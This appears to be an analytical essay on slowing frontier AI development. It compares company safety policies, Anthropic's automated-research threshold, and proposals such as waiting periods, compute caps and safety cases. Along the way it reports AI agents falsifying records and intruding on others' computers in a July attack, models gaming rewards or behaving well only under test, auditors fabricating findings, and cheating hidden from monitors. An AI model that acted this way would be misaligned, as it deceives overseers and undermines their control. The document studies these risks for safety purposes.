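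A year of careful work could make AI much safer if most of the danger comes from ordinary mistakes. Several such mistakes contributed to the July attack: the test included impossible tasks, agents that should have been isolated could communicate, and nobody responded effectively to two months of earlier misbehaviour. Competent staff with enough time can fix problems like these.

The o3 experiment points to a harder problem, which is that researchers cannot yet reliably tell what a model is trying to achieve when it behaves well. This will get harder if models become better at recognising tests. In that case, the risk might barely fall for several years and then drop sharply after a discovery that nobody could schedule, rather than halving each year.

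The evidence therefore favours Amodei's view that an extra year or two would be useful, but also Lifland's view that it would not be enough for superintelligence. Amodei does not explain in detail what researchers would have to discover in that time. Lifland has no measurement showing that they would need many years, but Hubinger acknowledged in September that Anthropic had no plan, which is a good reason to expect the work to take longer than Amodei hopes.

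### Using AI for safety research

AI could shorten the wait. If it made safety research ten times as fast, researchers could do a decade's work in a year. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI, and the companies already use them to test other models.

Safety research may still speed up less than capabilities research, because more of it needs careful checking by people. Suppose a safety project takes ten days, including two days in which people check the results. If AI does the other eight days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. A capabilities project that a computer could check instantly would be ten times as fast, so safety work would fall further behind even if AI were equally good at both.

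The companies could try to save time by having AI do the checking too, but this can go wrong. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. With simple rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

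Rosu and Wang solved much of the problem with a better reward. They had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they made half the training cases models with nothing wrong, so that the auditor would learn not to raise false alarms. The auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. This is encouraging because it suggests companies could train good auditors cheaply.

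Rosu and Wang could catch the bad auditors because they had planted the flaws themselves. Nobody knows in advance what flaws a new frontier model has. If an auditor reports none, it might be right, it might have missed one, or, if it is untrustworthy, it might be hiding one. Rosu and Wang also cite research in which auditing systems that companies use in practice largely failed against models that researchers had deliberately made hard to audit.

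METR's investigators faced the same difficulty when they studied the attack. The three of them could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 very long records in the six days they had, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search missed several cases of falsified records, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models OpenAI had been testing when the attack began.

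A company could partly address this problem by using another developer's model as a checker, because that model is less likely to share the same flaws. It could also hire more people to check results, and give the AI mainly safety work that people can verify easily. A slowdown would make all of these measures more useful by giving reviewers more time to examine each model.

Delaying later would give researchers more capable AI assistants, which is an argument for saving some of the available time. But those assistants might also be better at hiding mistakes or pursuing their own aims. Researchers need to develop good ways of checking AI's work while the models are still weak enough for people to catch them doing this.

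### Results that would show the time was well spent

OpenAI could start by identifying what in the training made the agents willing to take part in the July attack. Its researchers would then have to change that training and put new agents in a similar situation, with impossible tasks and a way to communicate, but different enough that the agents did not recognise it. If the agents reported the broken tasks and left other people's computers alone, the company would have some evidence that the change had worked.

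Companies could repeat the o3 experiment at several stages in the training of each new model, including after safety training. If the difference between the two copies stayed close to zero, that would be good evidence that developers had learned to prevent this form of reward-seeking. Outside evaluators should choose the documents and tasks, since a company could otherwise train its model to pass.

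New methods also have to work on frontier models. Developers often penalise a model when a monitor catches it cheating, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines what the model learns from detected cheating to one set of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then deletes that set. This can also remove cheating that the monitor never detected. The researchers have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors. Extra time would let them find out whether it works on a frontier model without making the model much less useful.

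Van der Weij and colleagues' framework could help researchers move from finding bad traits to predicting them. Before a large training run, a company could give outside evaluators its predictions of which traits would become more common and by how much. Several accurate sets of predictions in a row would show that the company understood the effects of its training. The equivalent test for AI auditors would be to find flaws that a separate team had hidden in a frontier model, without raising false alarms about models without hidden flaws.

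A fall in reported incidents would be weaker evidence. Some of the agents in July were already trying to falsify their records, so fewer reports might mean that agents had become better at hiding what they did. Higher spending on safety would be even weaker evidence, because a company can spend a lot on research that doesn't work.

If a year of slower development produced none of these results, Amodei would have good reason to accept Lifland's longer estimate. Developers would also have to ask whether they were working on the right problems, because another year of the same research might achieve just as little.

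## What company safety policies require when AI speeds up research

A company's written safety policy could require it to delay development even when its executives would rather continue. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its own policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Meeting the threshold committed the company to tighter security, closer monitoring and more reporting, but not to stopping, except in situations that may be rare.

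### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. That is close to research parity. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which could come much earlier and has three conditions:

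1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
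3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year, which would have taken three years at the old rate.

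In July Anthropic excluded from the threshold the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at the old rate. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but Anthropic would not count this because the trend might simply continue at a steady pace. The exclusion fits the company's aim of having the threshold mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". However, a company in that position would still depend on AI for much of its research, and overseeing that research could be just as hard as if progress had actually doubled.

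### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

Anthropic plans five measures for this stage:

- It will complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, whether by staff or by AI systems.
- It will test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings.
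- Its own testers will become better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses.
- It will report publicly on all of this, and at least one outside expert will review the reports.

None of these steps halts development. Anthropic finished one of them on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company built an automated system for finding weaknesses and compared it with bug bounties on its safeguards against biological weapons. This should make the models harder to misuse, but it doesn't give anyone more time to study the next model.

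The policy also makes much more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold have a safety case, a documented argument that its models are safe enough. The argument should cover risks from users, thieves backed by powerful states, the AI systems themselves, and the company's own staff, up to the chief executive. The developer should also consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence, since AI might be producing much of it by then. A company that applied these recommendations strictly might have to stop development for a long time, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

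Anthropic does make narrower promises that depend on its competitors. In the table, an "advanced model" is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has an advanced model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
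| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with an advanced model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries people who want a delay. Amodei has remarked that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead will probably be rare. Even if Anthropic had that evidence and stopped, the promise would lapse once its rivals caught up.

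In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances it considers appropriate (Anthropic 2026, log of policy changes). In the current version of the policy, the company adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations its promises do not cover. This gives some indication of its intentions, but it leaves the decision to the people the policy is supposed to constrain.

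### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Under a stricter policy that lasted until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training if its AI reached a certain threshold and the company could not be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive told TIME that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The rewritten policy gives the same reason and adds that a developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

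*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy. It points out that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical and asks whether Anthropic broke its promises and whether it benefited from people acting on them.

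The warning is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it does little to defend the old policy as a safeguard, because competition is what would tempt a company to continue when it should stop. Anthropic also issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and twice changed how it defines the threshold for automated research. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened outside review, but a rule that a company can rewrite this easily is unlikely to force it to do anything.

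### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table compares Anthropic's policy with the 2025 versions of those two frameworks, which may have changed since.

| Policy | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI, or AI can replace the whole research staff | Safeguards and reports, with a delay only in the situations above |
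| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Safeguards, mainly tighter security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
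| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, or can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Safeguards, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

Only OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a halt regardless of what competitors are doing, and even there the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The halt could also come very late. At an acceleration factor of 5, a company makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in 15, so waiting several months to confirm the speedup would allow at least one more generation of models. A superhuman research agent might trigger the halt sooner, but only if OpenAI decided it had built one.

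OpenAI's "automated research intern" sounds close to the "High" level, which requires better security. Google DeepMind's safety case could slow research more, because it applies to internal use. The length of any delay would depend on how hard the company found it to satisfy its own reviewers.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

METR had been unhappy with Anthropic's reasoning about automated research since the company's February risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as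 a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

By the summer, the possibility that Anthropic had overlooked was the main issue. In August the company estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again rated the risk from automated research as low. It described the model as much less capable than the company's researchers and engineers, and as speeding up their work in line with existing trends.

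In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning of danger. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

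Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She used METR's estimate for October, so her conclusion doesn't contradict what those researchers thought about July. But METR's central figures imply that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, and the policy's threshold is twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without AI. Anthropic would therefore have fallen a little short on what it had observed so far, though the figures are uncertain enough that it could easily have crossed the threshold.

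The policy also lets Anthropic count acceleration that it expects, and the company did so. Zinner compares three versions of the filing for Anthropic's share offering. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

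A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. METR (2026) had examined the model in September and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic could say without contradiction that no current model met the threshold but that its research as a whole did.

The distinction could affect what Anthropic has to do, because its promises to delay concern individual models that cross the threshold. On the better reading, the promise that covers Anthropic when it is the leading company could already apply, since it includes a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" and the November decision rests on future models. That promise would still require clear evidence that no competitor was close. Someone who wanted to avoid a delay could argue instead that no promise applies because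 Anthropic has not yet identified a model that crosses the threshold.

Relying on expectations is sensible because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after it has produced a model. But relying on them also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic expected to speed up research, by how much, or when. METR saw the company's forecasts but could not publish them. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision and would report further.

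On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its safety policy. The day before, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Signatories included psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage.

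Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the October filing similarly. On this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If so, reaching the threshold is both a danger and a commercial success, which gives executives a strong reason to treat it as compatible with continued development. Just before selling shares, Anthropic did disclose that it had met the threshold, even though the news could have frightened buyers. But companies that sell shares can face lawsuits if they hide known risks, so securities law may have prompted the disclosure as much as the safety policy did.

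### Who could stop a project

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk report is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. But if the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

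This exception comes closest to giving the trust a veto, and it covers the argument a company in a race is most likely to use. But it applies only if someone acknowledges how much the argument matters. Executives who concluded that their models posed little risk would not need the argument and could proceed without the trust's approval.

The trust can also intervene through the board, but more slowly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it can elect and remove a majority of the directors. If it thought the company was being reckless, it could appoint directors who would order a halt or replace the chief executive. That could take weeks or months, while a training run continued. The trustees would also need to know about the danger. The policy requires Anthropic to brief them regularly and lets them demand an outside review of any risk report.

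The seven founders have separate power through a company they own, which will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust could not reliably stop a project that both groups wanted to continue. The founders' share would also protect a pause they wanted, because ordinary shareholders who were losing money could not outvote them.

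Anthropic employees can raise concerns and anonymously report breaches of the policy, but they have no formal power to halt a model. At least 200 of them see each final risk report in full. Before July, Anthropic had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information was very sensitive.

OpenAI's framework likewise leaves the decision to the company's leaders. An internal safety group advises them, and a board committee oversees them. In all these arrangements, the people with the most authority to stop a project would also have the most to explain to investors if they stopped it.

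### What outsiders inside a company can do

Embedded evaluators can make it harder for executives to quietly ignore a threshold, and the evaluators' position has improved quickly. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the danger of sabotage by the company's models. It did not veto the review or redact anything, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the November assessment of acceleration, METR had an explicit right to tell readers about redactions.

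Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, who publish independently but may have to remove confidential information or delay publication.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run. They can warn the public, a government or a rival company, but they depend on someone else to act. Redactions like those in METR's November assessment weaken such warnings, because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator.

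The pace of the reviews is another limit. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outside reviewers then have 30 days to comment. If progress doubles in speed, six months between reports would bring as much change as a year did before. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. The analysis is due within 30 days of that determination, and the company can use the model in the meantime.

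Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

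The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to inform an evaluator. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. To help evaluators be effective, a company could give staff written permission to answer evaluators' questions and let the evaluators, rather than managers, decide what is relevant.

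### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes withheld a model, but usually from customers rather than from their own researchers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone but limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations, because Mythos 5.1 will help with more tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where attackers can use the same help. This restriction reduces the risk of misuse without slowing Anthropic's research.

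On November 30, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause could cost the company a lot of money, which makes it a more convincing sign of restraint than another promise. But it would slow research only if Anthropic also restricted its own use of the models. The company's 14-day wait and its delay to the main training of its next model do more to slow research.

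These steps came less than three weeks after Anthropic declared the threshold met, so that decision may have influenced them. But Amodei describes Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps towards the law he wants, and hopes to formalise them over time. OpenAI's September pause in training likewise followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the company resumed work without needing any outside body to agree that it was safe.

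## How each kind of delay would work and how much time it would gain

A longer delay can gain less time than a shorter one. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 14-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if developers kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over the work. The wait gains more time because it affects every kind of capabilities research, whereas researchers can continue almost all their other work while a training run is on hold.

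### Later releases and later training runs

Delaying public release restricts customers but not the company's own researchers. Outsiders would notice if the company broke a promise to delay, though it could get around the promise by selling the model to selected partners. According to Parekh, Anthropic's pause on general releases will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

Delaying a release could even speed up a company's research, because serving a popular new model takes a lot of compute, some of which could go to researchers instead. But the delay might also slow rivals. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the output of American models, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect them to advance more slowly if American companies have weaker models to copy. Keeping a strong model private would also slow them somewhat.

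Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, which it moved from November to January. In the meantime, its researchers can test ideas on smaller models, prepare better data and improve the models they already have. The run will then use what they learn, so the finished model should be better than one trained in November, and the company recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks two or three days is a slight underestimate of the time this delay would gain.

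An embedded evaluator could check this kind of delay fairly easily, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks. The company could still get around the delay by calling the first part of the run an experiment, or by continuing to train its previous model and giving the result a new name.

The six weeks may be more useful than Lifland's figure suggests, because Anthropic is using them to make the next model harder to steal. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely in recent months, and is now moving over 100 more, including several senior leaders. Many of these people used to work on making models more capable, so moving them should slow that work too. Anthropic says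 it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

### A waiting period before AI research

Under a waiting period, AI research continues with older models until the new one has completed its wait. A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives a detailed version:

1. During training, the company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. It sends an outside auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact model.
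2. For a set number of days after that, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The law might start at 10 days and work up to 90.
3. The company may keep training the model during the wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint, for example to counter a harmful model that is already doing damage.

The rule covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company couldn't avoid the wait by making many small improvements, because they would eventually add up to a substantial one. The post rejects a stricter rule that would also stop further training, since that would give companies a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused until training resumed.

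The wait gives testers time before a new model starts work on the company's own research. Some problems, such as misbehaviour by large groups of agents or during very long tasks, are hard to find quickly, so the wait may need to grow as models improve. According to Lifland and colleagues, a long wait also postpones the moment when AI systems could sabotage AI research or train the next model to share their goals.

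Anthropic's version is simpler. The 14 days begin when training ends and apply only to models that advance the frontier, and staff can use the new model for safety and security work immediately. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model.

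Amodei proposes that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Even the initial wait is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. The difference makes sense if he fears losing ground to rivals that don't wait, but it means Anthropic's experiment will provide little evidence about the downsides of a wait of 60 days or more. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer delay, in which companies would do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

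To check compliance, an auditor would need records of which model handled each internal request and what the request was for. Logging the model is easy, but recording the purpose is harder, especially if safety work is exempt, because a tool that a new model writes for the safety team may also be useful to everyone else. A company could also train an older model on the new model's answers, which would pass on some of the new model's skill without anyone using it directly for research.

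A rule that applied only inside the company that built a model would leave another gap, because researchers elsewhere could use the model as soon as it went on sale. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes rules that cover only internal use from rules that also cover outside users.

### Six generations of models

Häggström's figure of 84 days for six 14-day waits is correct only if nothing else advances during them. In practice, research continues with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided.

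Suppose that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, the previous model does as much research as the new one would do in about 9.3 days (14 / 1.5). The wait therefore sets the company back by about 4.7 days. Over six generations that comes to 28 days, a third of Häggström's figure. In general, the total delay in days is

*n* × *W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

where *n* is the number of generations, *W* is the length of each wait, and *s* is how many times as fast research goes with each new model as with the last. The table shows the result for six generations.

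| Speed of research with each new model, compared with the last | Total delay from 14-day waits | Total delay from 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 14 days | 60 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 28 days | 120 days |
| 2 times as fast | 42 days | 180 days |
| Research stops completely during each wait | 84 days | 360 days |

A waiting period slows researchers only a little when each model is slightly more useful than the last, and much more when each is a big improvement. The calculation also assumes that each wait ends before the next model is ready. If a new model arrived every month, a 60-day wait would leave researchers two generations behind, and the delay would be longer than the table shows. A fixed wait therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, which is when people who fear an intelligence explosion most want a restriction.

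### What the published estimates say

Amodei has compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the gains are modest because, as in the example, researchers carry on with a model that is only slightly behind.

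The table sets their results beside those of the AI Futures Project.

| Delay | What it postpones | Estimated gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
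| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates for waiting periods differ mainly because they are for delays to different milestones. Developers would train more models on the way to a later milestone, so they would go through more waiting periods. With a 14-day wait, the time gained grows from two weeks at full automation of AI research to a little over five weeks at superintelligence. It grows in much the same way with the longer wait.

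These estimates agree, but they aren't independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of automated research, and Lifland's figures come from the same family of models. If these models are wrong about how quickly better AI speeds up research, all the estimates will be wrong. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide ranges. The 60-to-90-day estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland describes as generous.

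A variant of the model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale, which AI can practise because researchers can check the answer. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the variant predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast at the second, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, far more than any waiting period in the table would gain, so the figure of 126 days is much less precise than it looks.

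The estimates are still useful for comparing delays. They also support Gould and Bostock's view that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. The 60-day wait would gain about two days for every day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of about six months. If only Anthropic waited, the date when somebody built superintelligence might hardly change.

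### A cap on compute for research

Under a cap on research compute, a company can still use its other chips to serve customers, detect misuse or do safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of the company's compute to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. A cap of zero would be a pause. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a pause by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers.

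Larsen and Dean describe how a company would prove that it was obeying the cap:

1. It logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and what code and data it used.
2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and adjust the totals because some chips are faster than others.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
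4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. This rule would remove much of the incentive to relabel useful projects as safety work, but it would also discourage some good safety research. The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues would instead reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to develop better training methods would have to show them to its competitors.

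A company could evade a cap by renting chips that the auditor doesn't know about, or by misclassifying its research. Larsen and Dean point out that staff under pressure may interpret doubtful cases in the company's favour without deliberately lying. They want companies eventually to include the figures in financial disclosures, where a false statement would have legal consequences. They think stricter auditing could reduce the error to as little as about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That would be a serious breach, but only about a third of the 64% in their example.

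Leicht is less confident and thinks limits on resources such as compute would be fairly easy to game. Even if a company honestly followed a cap on the share of its compute used for research, its research compute would keep growing as its total compute grew. In ronbodkin's model, total compute grows by about 180% a year, so a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would be back to its original amount of research compute after about 17 months. Regulators could avoid this by lowering the share over time or by capping the amount of research compute instead. One proposal from the AI Futures Project would limit companies to a tenth of what they were spending on compute at the end of 2026.

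Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, though they call the estimate rough. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put more lasting rules in place. A cap removes most of the compute for experiments on the first day, whereas a waiting period has little effect until a company has a new model to hold back. elifland and romeo rate caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally combine the two. They think the choice is close enough that advocates should support whichever is politically easier.

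How the freed compute is used may matter as much as the delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, which is almost the opposite of Larsen and Dean's proposal. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this reduces it to 51% in the model without delaying capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research reduced the risk by at most one more percentage point.

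This is a reasonable argument for spending more on safety whether or not anyone slows down. It is a weaker argument against delay, because Gan's model limits how long the regulator can postpone any capability and so can't show what a long delay would achieve. Gan also assumes that more compute leads to more safety. If researchers mainly need time to think of better methods, extra chips will help them less.

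### Permission through a safety case

Under a safety-case rule, outside auditors must accept a company's argument that a model is safe before the company can deploy it. If the argument doesn't convince them, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their objections. The delay might range from nothing, for a company with good evidence, to years for a company without it.

An auditor can easily see whether a company has submitted a safety case but would find it much harder to judge whether the case is correct. The company writes the argument and produces most of the evidence. It could choose favourable tests, or honestly report good results from a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A company with a weak case could therefore avoid a delay without breaking any rule.

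This is one of the AI Futures Project's main reasons for preferring other methods for now. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while companies pressed them to say yes. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval.

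Westover also objects that dangerous deployments are only part of the problem. Someone could steal a company's methods and use them to build a dangerous model that the company would never have deployed. A rule that stops development only when a model looks dangerous may also take effect too late, a worry Christiano shares. And a company that accepts a burdensome limit today gives rivals and foreign governments better evidence that it is serious than one that promises to stop later.

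Westover worries less that auditors with no clear standard might favour some companies over others, or block development for so long that an adversary overtook the United States. Westover therefore fears both that auditors would approve too much and that they would approve too little. It is consistent to fear both if nobody can predict how auditors will decide, and a cap would at least be predictable. In the meantime, Westover would limit research compute, require a six-month wait, or ban using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

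Amodei prefers safety standards because, unlike a cap, they reward a company for making its models safer. His proposal would block the training of some models as well as their deployment, and would require better security as well as better safety, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This avoids part of Westover's objection, because a company with poor protection against theft could fail the standards before it had built the model. Amodei's colleague Hubinger likewise prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute, mostly as part of a system based on assessing risk.

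In August the AI Futures Project itself described a limit on risk as its best guess at the ideal system, if governments could run it well. Under one version, a company would have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Companies would then have a reason to use safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and could move faster whenever they had strong evidence of safety. A cap doesn't reward companies for using safer methods or for producing evidence of safety. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can measure the risk well enough yet.

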